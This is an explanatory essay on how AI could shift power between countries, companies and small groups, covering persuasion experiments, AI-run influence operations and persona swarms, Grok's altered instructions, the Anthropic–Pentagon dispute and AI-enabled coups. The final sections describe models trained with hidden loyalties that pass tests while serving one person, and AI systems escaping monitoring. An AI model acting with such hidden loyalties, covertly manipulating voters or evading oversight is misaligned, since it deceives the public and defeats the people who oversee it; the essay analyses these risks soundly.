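Growth can also differ between countries because some make better use of the same technology. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that this decided past contests between great powers. In his account, the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through the most industries gains the most from it, and doing so takes decades and a large supply of ordinary engineers. He thinks this matters much more than inventing the technology or dominating the most glamorous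 new industry.

In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals. The United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through many kinds of manufacturing, trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, and became the leading industrial economy. In the 1980s, Japan was ahead in consumer electronics and some important computer chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, and Ding argues that this was because American firms adopted computers more widely.

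Ding's theory rests on only a few cases, and the countries differed in other ways, such as the United States' huge domestic market and abundant raw materials. But the theory is a useful corrective to how people often judge which country leads in AI. China received nearly 70% of the world's AI patents in 2024–25, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. If Ding is right, that share is a weaker guide to China's prospects than how many of its ordinary firms use AI well.

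Two RAND publications suggest that coping with AI's consequences matters as well as adopting it. In a RAND podcast (2026), Michael Mazarr argues that the countries that thrive may be those that best handle the social shocks of AI. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* suggests that a country well prepared for AI accidents and misuse could eventually overtake the one that won the initial race to develop AI.

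The advantage Ding describes, which comes from better adoption, builds up slowly. If one country grew one percentage point a year faster than another of the same size, its economy would be about 50% larger after 40 years. That is enough to change which country leads the world, but far too little to make the other irrelevant. Adoption could produce a decisive gap only if it fed back into growth as strongly as it does in Sytsma's flywheel, and the flywheel produced only two of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps.

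### From output to power

Sytsma distinguishes a decisive economic advantage from coercion. A country whose economy is a hundred times larger than another's can't compel anything until its government turns some of the output into weapons, aid, bribes or threats to cut off trade.

With a large enough gap, the leader can match everyone else's military spending with a small share of its output. In year 18 of the worked example, the leader produces 600 and everyone else 100. If the others spend 30% of their output on their armed forces, the leader can match them with 5% of its own. It could also afford very inefficient defences. Against missiles with good decoys, a defender might have to spend $6 for every $1 the attacker spends. A leader with six times the attacker's output could do that by spending the same share of its output as the attacker. In year 10, when the leader is only twice as large,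 it would have to spend three times the attacker's share.

The output has to be of the right kind, though. A country could have an enormous economy built on software, films and drug designs and still be short of missiles, as the United States was in danger of being during the Iran campaign. The output also has to be under the leading country's control. If American companies own robot factories in Germany, the profits may go to American shareholders, but the German government can tax the factories and, in an emergency, seize them.

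Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. Sam Winter-Levy raised the cases of Russia and North Korea with Davidson, who accepted that he had overlooked deterrence. But Davidson replied that an economic lead as large as he had in mind would bring a technological lead, which could eventually allow the leader to destroy a rival's nuclear forces. The peaceful route to dominance then depends on a disarming strike, or at least on the ability to carry one out.

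Economic size has more effect on countries that have no nuclear weapons and trade heavily with the leader. If the leader makes the best medicines and machines, and buys most of what a small country exports, it can get its way by threatening to stop trading. It doesn't need 98% of world output for that. In the worked example, it would have two-thirds by year 10, when its economy is growing 10% a year and the others 5%. Refusing to sell would also slow diffusion, which could help preserve the lead. But using the threat often would give the leader's customers a strong reason to trade with one another instead.

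## Persuasion and influence operations

Persuasion could change what a government or its voters want, whereas a threat to stop trading can make a government accept something it would still rather refuse.

An influence campaign can change people's attitudes without giving its sponsor power. It might convince a voter that a tariff is unfair, but she may still stay at home on election day. Even if she votes and her candidate wins, the sponsor gains power only if the new government does something the old one would have refused to do.

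Even a short conversation can affect people's attitudes and behaviour differently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. AI models spent about seven minutes trying to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, while a control group talked with an AI about something neutral. The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

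But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not collect the most signatures. Across the versions, the correlation between the two effects was close to zero. Giving people facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change their attitudes, yet it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. The changes of attitude came mostly from people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A campaign that needs converts therefore has a different task from one that needs its supporters to act. (A signature costs only a name and an email address, so the results may not carry over to harder things.)

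### What counts as an influence operation

Unlike other persuasion, an influence operation usually hides who is behind it or what they want. Someone who collects money in a charity's jacket is openly an advocate, and a listener can allow for that. An advertiser pays for attention and normally has to be identifiable. The same sentence about a tariff could appear in a party leaflet, a paid advert, or posts by 500 invented factory workers. Readers of the posts would be wrong about who was speaking and how many people agreed.

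OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI banned. The accounts originated in Russia and promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an "expert community" based in Israel. Readers of the institute's material would have had no reason to connect it to Russia.

Most experiments on AI persuasion tested how much a model can persuade a person who is already talking to it. They did not test deception, so they can't show whether a covert campaign could find such people, or what would happen if those people learned who was behind it.

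### Conversations with voters

In a 2025 Nature paper, Hause Lin and colleagues reported the best-known experiment on an actual election. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for that candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later.

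People who began as opponents moved more. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the average effect of political adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that a couple of points was "not a huge effect" but substantially more than adverts usually achieve.

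The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where the team ran similar experiments around the 2025 national elections. The effects reached double digits on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most Americans had probably heard a lot about Trump by 2024 and much less about psychedelics, so there was more room for new arguments about psychedelics. This suggests AI persuasion will work best on issues voters haven't thought much about, which are also the issues they are least likely to base their choice of government on.

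### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of why AI persuades. Nearly 77,000 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and the researchers compared their opinions afterwards with those of a control group. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In follow-up interviews a month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

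Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training adding about 1.6 percentage points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because of the further training they received after the initial run.

The researchers also trained for persuasion directly, using 56,283 conversations to build a second model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, making it roughly as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. The method added much less to models that large developers had already trained heavily.

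A few months' lead in frontier models matters less for persuasion than for hacking, because a country or political party that can't get the best model can train a free one to persuade. To do so, it needs conversations in which someone has measured how much people's opinions changed, and these are harder to get than the model.

Personalisation, which many people fear most, added only 0.43 points on average. Models given a participant's initial views, or those views plus age, gender and politics, were little more persuasive than models given no information about the participant. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

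Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain in persuasion from interaction, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. The second study's sample was so large that chance is very unlikely to explain the gain, but the gain may depend on the topic and on how the model uses its turns.

Models were most persuasive when told to use facts and evidence. They moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

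Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 of the claims and found that about 81% were accurate overall, but the share fell in the most persuasive settings. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the combination of settings that the researchers estimated to be the most persuasive, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

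The errors don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. Instructing one model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors probably occur because a model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes runs out of good ones. False claims can hurt a campaign that cares about its reputation, because a rival can collect and publish them, but a covert campaign can abandon the accounts that made them.

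### AI against debaters and canvassers

A model that persuades better than an advert could still persuade less well than a skilled person. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy issues without learning whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

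| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change in attitude, in points | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
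| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with the AI to study | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues themselves, and the best performers won prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they could talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards they used more facts and wrote longer messages, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

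The AI's lead in this setting seems to come mostly from how much it can write in a short time. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. The human persuaders had neither prepared text nor permission to paste it, so an organisation with both might close some of the gap.

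In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Each participant could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI by about 21 pence. However, the canvassers, who normally raise money by talking to strangers, had to type, and they might have done better in person. Giving away pennies from a bonus is also easier than signing up for a monthly payment.

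Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. People running an influence campaign would therefore have to keep talking to their targets to make a change last, and the experiments don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

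### What real campaigns have achieved

Covert campaigns already use AI, but public reports mostly describe what they produced. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had acted against more than 40 networks of all kinds, including scammers and hackers, since February 2024. The operators mostly added AI to methods they already used. In June 2025, OpenAI described comment spam that apparently came from the Philippines and covert influence attempts with possible links to Russia and Iran.

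Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that someone associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and that ChatGPT refused. The same user asked it to edit status reports about other covert operations, and OpenAI inferred from these that Chinese police were running a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent.

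The operations that OpenAI exposed in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) drew anywhere from almost no views to tens of thousands. The number seemed to depend on how popular an account already was, not on whether AI had written its posts. Another campaign, which posted cartoons of the Philippine president taking drugs, got the lowest rating on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an operation spreads. OpenAI found it on one platform and saw no sign that it had reached a wider audience.

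Other operators have used AI to save labour. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to spread criticism of the United States, and that asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several platforms automatically. Software Plaza's *Claude AI exploited in global influence campaign using 100+ fake political personas* describes a 2025 case, exposed by Anthropic, in which an operator used Claude to run more than 100 invented personas and keep each one's opinions consistent across languages. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) still included influence operations among its seven kinds of misuse.

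These companies can usually see only views and replies, which don't show whether anybody changed their mind. Suppose one operation gets 50,000 views, each from a different voter, and each view works as well as a whole conversation in which 3% of people switch sides and half of them stay switched. That would be 750 votes, which is surely an overestimate because a glance at a cartoon persuades less than a conversation.

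The record is also incomplete. OpenAI and Anthropic can catch misuse of their own models, and they have an interest in publicising the campaigns they stop. An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own computers would not appear in either company's reports, and the most competent operators have the most reason to work that way.

### GoLaxy and the swarms

The Chinese company GoLaxy may be one of them. A research institute affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded it in 2010. There is no public confirmation that the government controls it directly (Defense One, 2025). The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *The GoLaxy Documents* is an archive of papers describing the company's work.

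DiMolfetta reports in *Researchers detail new 'gray zone conflict' in AI-driven Chinese propaganda* that the company has built profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. Its "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, collects millions of pieces of data a day, draws up psychological profiles and generates personas to match, according to a Lawfare podcast with the Vanderbilt researchers. They say the company used it during the 2020 protests in Hong Kong and Taiwan's 2024 election.

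GoPro's effect is much less certain. According to the New York Times story reproduced in the AI Incident Database, GoLaxy privately claimed that it could reshape public opinion for the Chinese government, but it had a commercial reason to claim this even if it was false. In Taiwan, Lai Ching-te, the candidate Beijing liked least, won the presidency, although his party lost its majority in the legislature. Neither result shows what would have happened without GoLaxy.

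Vanderbilt researchers Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson accept that older operations, with their generic bots and poor content, "probably had limited impact". In an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), they argue that AI has changed this because propaganda can now slip quietly into everyday discussion. The archive supports them on intention and investment. GoLaxy is part of a larger industry. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes how Chinese firms sell the state tools for censorship, surveillance and propaganda, so the state doesn't have to build everything itself.

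A more ambitious method would use many AI personas at once. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) warns of "swarms" of personas that coordinate themselves, join online communities and create a false appearance of agreement. Each persona would have its own history and manner and would adjust to the replies it got, whereas older bot networks mostly repeated one message.

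Swarms would influence a person by showing her what her neighbours seem to think, whereas the chatbots in the experiments gave people arguments. If forty apparent members of a local parents' group oppose a vaccine, a parent who supports it may keep quiet without changing her mind, and other parents then see even less support. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* calls this illusion of agreement the main danger.

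The warning is about what such systems could do and includes no measured effect on any population. The personas' accounts would also have to pass the platforms' checks, and their coordination could expose them. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for agreement that is statistically unlikely among independent people. The personas in a swarm could disagree with each other more often to try to avoid detection, but they would then look less like a consensus.

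### From the laboratory to an election

To affect an election, a persuader has to reach voters, change their votes and keep them changed until they vote. If r is the share of voters it reaches, s the share of those who switch and k the share of switchers who stay switched, then the share of all voters it wins is

r × s × k.

If an influence operation reaches 20% of voters, 3% of them switch candidates and half of those stay switched, it changes the votes of 0.2 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.003, or 0.3%, of voters. The margin moves by 0.6 points because each switcher takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other.

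| Case | Reached | Switched | Stayed switched | Share of voters won | Change in margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 20% | 3% | 50% | 0.3% | 0.6 points |
| Small reach | 2% | 3% | 50% | 0.03% | 0.06 |
| Large reach | 60% | 3% | 50% | 0.9% | 1.8 |
| Few switch | 20% | 1% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Many switch | 20% | 10% | 50% | 1% | 2 |
| Effect fades | 20% | 3% | 14% | 0.08% | 0.17 |
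| Everything goes badly | 2% | 1% | 14% | 0.003% | 0.006 |
| Everything goes well | 60% | 10% | 100% | 6% | 12 |

A shift of 0.6 points can decide a close election. Joe Biden won Arizona and Georgia in 2020 by about 0.3 and 0.2 points. But the last two rows differ by a factor of about 2,000, so the calculation's accuracy depends on its inputs.

The 3% has some basis in Lin's experiment. *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters*, a summary on Briefly, reports that one in 35 people who had said they would not vote for Trump changed their minds after talking with the pro-Trump bot, as did one in 21 of those who had said they would not vote for Harris after talking with the pro-Harris bot. In Canada and Poland, the figure was about one in ten. These are shares of a candidate's opponents. If a campaign talked to voters at random, about half would already agree with it, so persuading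 3% of opponents would change the minds of only about 1.5% of everyone it reached.

The 50% figure is also probably too high unless the conversations happen shortly before the vote. About a third of the effect remained after a month in Lin's experiment, and about 14% after five to ten months in the debater study. These figures describe average attitudes rather than individual votes, so they are only a rough guide to how many switchers would switch back.

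The biggest unknown is how many people a campaign could reach. Reaching 20% of voters in a US presidential election would mean getting about 31 million people to discuss politics with a machine for several minutes each. At the roughly £12 an hour that participants in the debater study earned, 31 million 14-minute conversations would cost about £87 million. That is little compared with the billions of dollars spent on an American presidential race, so money is not the main obstacle. A campaign that offered to pay 31 million people to talk to its chatbot could not hide the offer, and the people who accepted might not be the ones it needed to persuade.

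Even a good model can't persuade people who ignore its messages, and most people have little reason to engage unless they are paid. All three Hackenburg studies raise this problem, which applies most to the long, dense conversations that persuade best. American campaigns are trying to overcome it, and some reportedly use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters.

### Trust and small campaign effects

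So far, labeling a message as AI-generated doesn't seem to be enough to make people discount it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved opinions by about 9.7 points on average. The effects of messages labeled as AI-written and messages labeled as human-written differed by only about one point, which could be chance. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it.

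By contrast, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less effective at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they had reason to see it as politically biased. People seem to accept arguments more readily from a machine than from an opponent. That is a disadvantage for a campaign whose chatbot is openly partisan, and it gives a dishonest campaign a reason to hide its chatbot's affiliation.

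Evidence from real elections is the best reason for doubt. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. They cite a 2018 review by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, whose best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero.

The review also covered canvassing, which appears to win hardly any converts before a general election, even though professional canvassers moved attitudes by almost 7 points in the debater study. The AI's effect in that study was a little less than twice the canvassers', so an AI with the same advantage before a general election would still win very few converts. This argument is weaker for issues than for candidates, because other field experiments have found that long conversations with canvassers can durably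 change opinions on particular policies. A foreign government that wanted a trade agreement might therefore do better to campaign on the agreement than on the election.

If a rival campaign reaches another 20% of voters with an equally good model, it wins back the same 0.3% and the margin returns to where it was. If the rival's model is slightly worse and switches 2.5% of the people it reaches instead of 3%, the campaign with the better model gains only 0.2 × (0.03 − 0.025) × 0.5 = 0.05% of voters, and the margin moves by 0.1 points. A tenfold difference in training would produce about this gap in switching rates if switching rises in line with attitudes.

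The calculation depends on the rival knowing that it has a competitor. A covert campaign could work for months before anyone responded to it. Some states can also block foreign campaigns at home while running their own abroad, so a lead in AI may matter less here than control over who can communicate with whom.

### When the persuader owns the assistant

The owner of a popular assistant already has an audience. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, and they start the conversations themselves. A change in ChatGPT's answers would reach them without fake accounts or invented personas.

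The same calculation gives such an owner a larger effect than the starting case above, even though each conversation is only a third as persuasive. If half of a country's voters use the owner's assistant, a change in its answers switches 1% of them, and they all stay switched because they keep hearing the same thing, the owner wins 0.5% of voters and moves the margin by a full point. A rival party also can't easily run a counter-campaign inside the same assistant. The 1% is again the least certain figure, since many people never ask an assistant about politics, and those who do may ask a different question from the one the owner cares about.

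An owner could also tilt a contest by choosing whom to help. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers can decide which positions their models will argue for, so power could go to the suppliers of persuasive AI even if every campaign had equal access to it. Suppliers do limit what their models will help with. ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Japan's prime minister, a refusal most people would welcome. But a refusal stops a campaign only if no other model will do the work, and small open-weight models can already persuade quite well.

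Grok, the assistant that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network, X, is the best test of what happens when the politics of an owner's assistant change. X users publicly ask Grok to settle political arguments. Three times in 2025, altered instructions or code visibly changed its answers.

In February, less than a week after xAI released Grok 3, users asked the model who spread the most misinformation. In the reasoning it displayed, they found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and said an employee had added it without asking anyone.

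On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions on unrelated subjects such as baseball. Users noticed within hours. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation early that morning, and promised to publish the instructions in future and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

In July, Grok praised Hitler in public posts after an update meant to make it blunter. xAI disabled its text replies and later said that the faulty code had been active for 16 hours.

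Users caught all three changes within days, and two of them within a day. Most covert networks take much longer to discover, which suggests that an owner can't push a crude message through a popular assistant for long. An owner who tries also risks losing customers and revenue, and anyone who doubts an answer can ask a rival's assistant the same question.

But these changes were the easiest to catch. One showed up in Grok's reasoning, another appeared in conversations about sport, and the third caused an international scandal. A careful owner would keep every answer defensible. It could have the assistant give three good arguments for one policy and two for the other, or describe one side's figures as disputed. If information density persuades people in ordinary use as it does in the experiments, the side with more facts would gain a little support each time.

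Outsiders could still detect a tilt like this by comparing many answers from before and after the change. Suppose 50% of an assistant's answers on some policy are favourable and the owner raises that to 52%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need about 10,000 answers from before it and 10,000 from after. That many answers are cheap to collect, but the first 10,000 must be collected before the owner makes the change. The researcher would also need to know that the assistant answers her test questions as it answers ordinary users, whose past conversations may affect its answers.

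Keeping the secret inside the company might be harder, because engineers would have to build and test a deliberate tilt, and any of them could reveal it. Changing the standing instructions takes far fewer people. If xAI's account of February and May is true, one person with the right access changed what Grok told users about politics, and the company found out from the public.

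## Who would hold the advantage

If one person with the right access could change Grok's answers to users, it isn't obvious that xAI as a whole holds the power its assistant brings. "America leads in AI" is even vaguer about who holds power, because it usually means that some companies in the United States have the best models. It doesn't establish whether the American government can use those models as it likes, or whether a few people at the top could use them without anyone else's consent.

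| Possible holder | What it controls | What it still needs | What could stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A government | Laws, armed force, public money | Models and engineers, and officials who obey | Courts, elections, suppliers or soldiers who refuse, other nuclear powers |
| A company | Its models and the means to improve them | Chips, electricity, customers, investors, permission to operate | Governments, its own staff, rivals with similar models |
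| A small group inside either | Orders, passwords or the training process | Enough people or AI systems that obey it | Colleagues, auditors, rival factions, AI that fails |
| An AI system | Whatever access people have given it | Computers, power, and people or robots for physical work | Monitoring, narrower access, shutdown |

### A government

Public money drove the discoveries behind nuclear weapons, space flight and the internet, so the American government had a large say in them from the start. AI relies more on private money, which gives the government less say. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that the government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. That is about 33 times as much, although the comparison leaves out military research and includes investments that have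 little to do with research.

A government has to get most of its AI from somebody else. It can buy a model, order a company to supply one, or build its own, but building one would mean competing with AI companies for engineers and chips. Stopping a company's work is much easier, as Anthropic's shutdown in the summer of 2026 showed, than compelling it, because a government can't order reluctant engineers to have good ideas.

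Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command in China, though its interests and those of the technology firms do not always overlap. He finds no settled balance between firms and the state in the United States.

Goldstein and Salib expect intact nuclear arsenals to keep protecting their owners' territory, so even a government with full control of the best AI would face limits abroad.

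### A company

A leading company knows more about its models than any regulator does, and it decides when to improve them and who gets the improvements. Segal thinks such companies could already cut weaker states off from models or computing in a dispute over tax or regulation. He adds that a company that reached superintelligence might use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power.

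For now, a company's data centres are on some country's territory, and that country's police can enter them. To defy its own government, a company would need a way to stop the police, or would have to make itself so useful that the government chose not to send them.

An AI company also needs its staff. In February 2026 more than 100 Google employees asked for limits on the military's use of the company's Gemini models, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). In March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor. Staff can do this because their employers would struggle to replace them. They will have less leverage if AI takes over more of their work.

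### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The case those employees joined is the best test so far of whether a state or an AI company prevails. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than its commercial customers, including permission for offensive cyber operations, but it always excluded two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These exclusions were only contractual promises. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

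In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the government makes military decisions, but argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

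On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier. Anthropic refused to agree.

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, but also that it would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* points out the tension between these two statements. American forces kept using Claude in the bombing of Iran, which began the next day.

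The Pentagon's argument, as given by its spokesman, Sean Parnell, was that it would not let "ANY company dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", Common Dreams reported. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a system the armed forces rely on. This is a reasonable worry, since nobody wants to discover during an operation that a tool won't do the next step. But it is mainly a reason to buy from someone else, and the measures of 27 February went much further.

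The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and it won in one and lost in the other.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and misused the first law. She said the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose the wider penalties.

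In Washington on 25 September, an appeals court upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that this law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the company would alter the model to block missions the Pentagon considered authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

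The judges also had different concerns. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access a model once it is running on a national security system. Katsas was concerned about how the company might design the model. Both concerns can be valid, because a company with no back door could still deliver a new version that refuses more tasks than the old one.

As of late November, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the Washington ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has, since 2018, reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Freedom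 Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

So far neither side has got what it wanted. The Pentagon does not have Claude on its own terms. Anthropic kept its two limits, but it says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, as CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports. Anthropic still held a record share sale in November.

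Anthropic and the government could both walk away because Claude was replaceable. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors. If only one company had a model that the armed forces thought they couldn't fight without, it could demand better terms, but the government would also have a much stronger reason to compel it to cooperate. The courts might well allow that. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation while the case went on, weighing the financial risk to "a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the order). If the government compelled a sole supplier, it would probably get access to the existing model but might lose the engineers who would have built the next one.

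### What the White House accord leaves open

Four days after the appeals ruling, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the same administration. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

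The reported terms concern how companies govern themselves. They don't restrict what the government may do with a model, so they would not have settled the argument over surveillance and autonomous weapons. They also don't bind Chinese developers or anyone who downloads an open-weight model.

Executives can also gain influence inside the government. In September Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel on future military technology. Its co-leaders are Elon Musk, former House speaker Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril. Three watchdog groups have sued over the panel's secrecy. On 23 November a judge who called its work "entirely opaque and closed to the public" ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The panel only gives advice, but it would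 be hard to say whether its recommendations increased the power of the state or of the companies.

### A small group inside either

Anyone who seizes power has so far needed help from many people. A president who cancels an election needs soldiers to hold the streets, officials to keep collecting taxes and technicians to keep the broadcasts running, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

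AI could make a plot harder to stop by reducing the number of people who have to cooperate. Suppose a plot needs 50 people, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing or informing on the others. The chance that all 50 cooperate is only about 8% (0.95^50 ≈ 0.08). If AI did most of the work and the plot needed just five people, the chance that all five cooperate would be about 77%. These figures are rough, because real plotters watch one another, so refusals tend to come together, and because a plot can survive a few refusals.

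*AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could make human help unnecessary.

In the most open of the three, a head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. Each replacement could look like ordinary modernisation. A soldier can recognise an illegal order and disobey it, but an autonomous weapon will do so only if someone built it to. This makes the dispute over "all lawful uses" more important than the contract itself, because in a crisis the people giving the orders may also decide what is lawful.

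Hidden loyalties would suit the head of an AI company better. The company could train a model to behave normally in every test while secretly serving one person. Armies and ministries would then buy the model, and it would act for that person when needed. If the company used its models to build their successors, each generation could pass the loyalty to the next, and very few people would have to know. The known changes to Grok were much cruder than this.

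The last route is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. A few senior people at a company or in a government could keep a far better model for themselves and use it to plan strategy, hack opponents, design weapons and sway the public. They would not need a loyal army at the start, because they could use the model to gain enough power to get one later. Developers already restrict some capabilities to chosen users, although those users are mostly organisations with many employees and their own overseers.

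### What stands in a plotter's way

A coup of the first kind would be hard to hide, because replacing much of an army takes years and legislators have to vote for the money. But they may vote for it if every purchase looks sensible, so visibility helps only if somebody sets a limit in advance. One such limit would be a rule that no AI weapon may obey a single person's orders against the country's own institutions.

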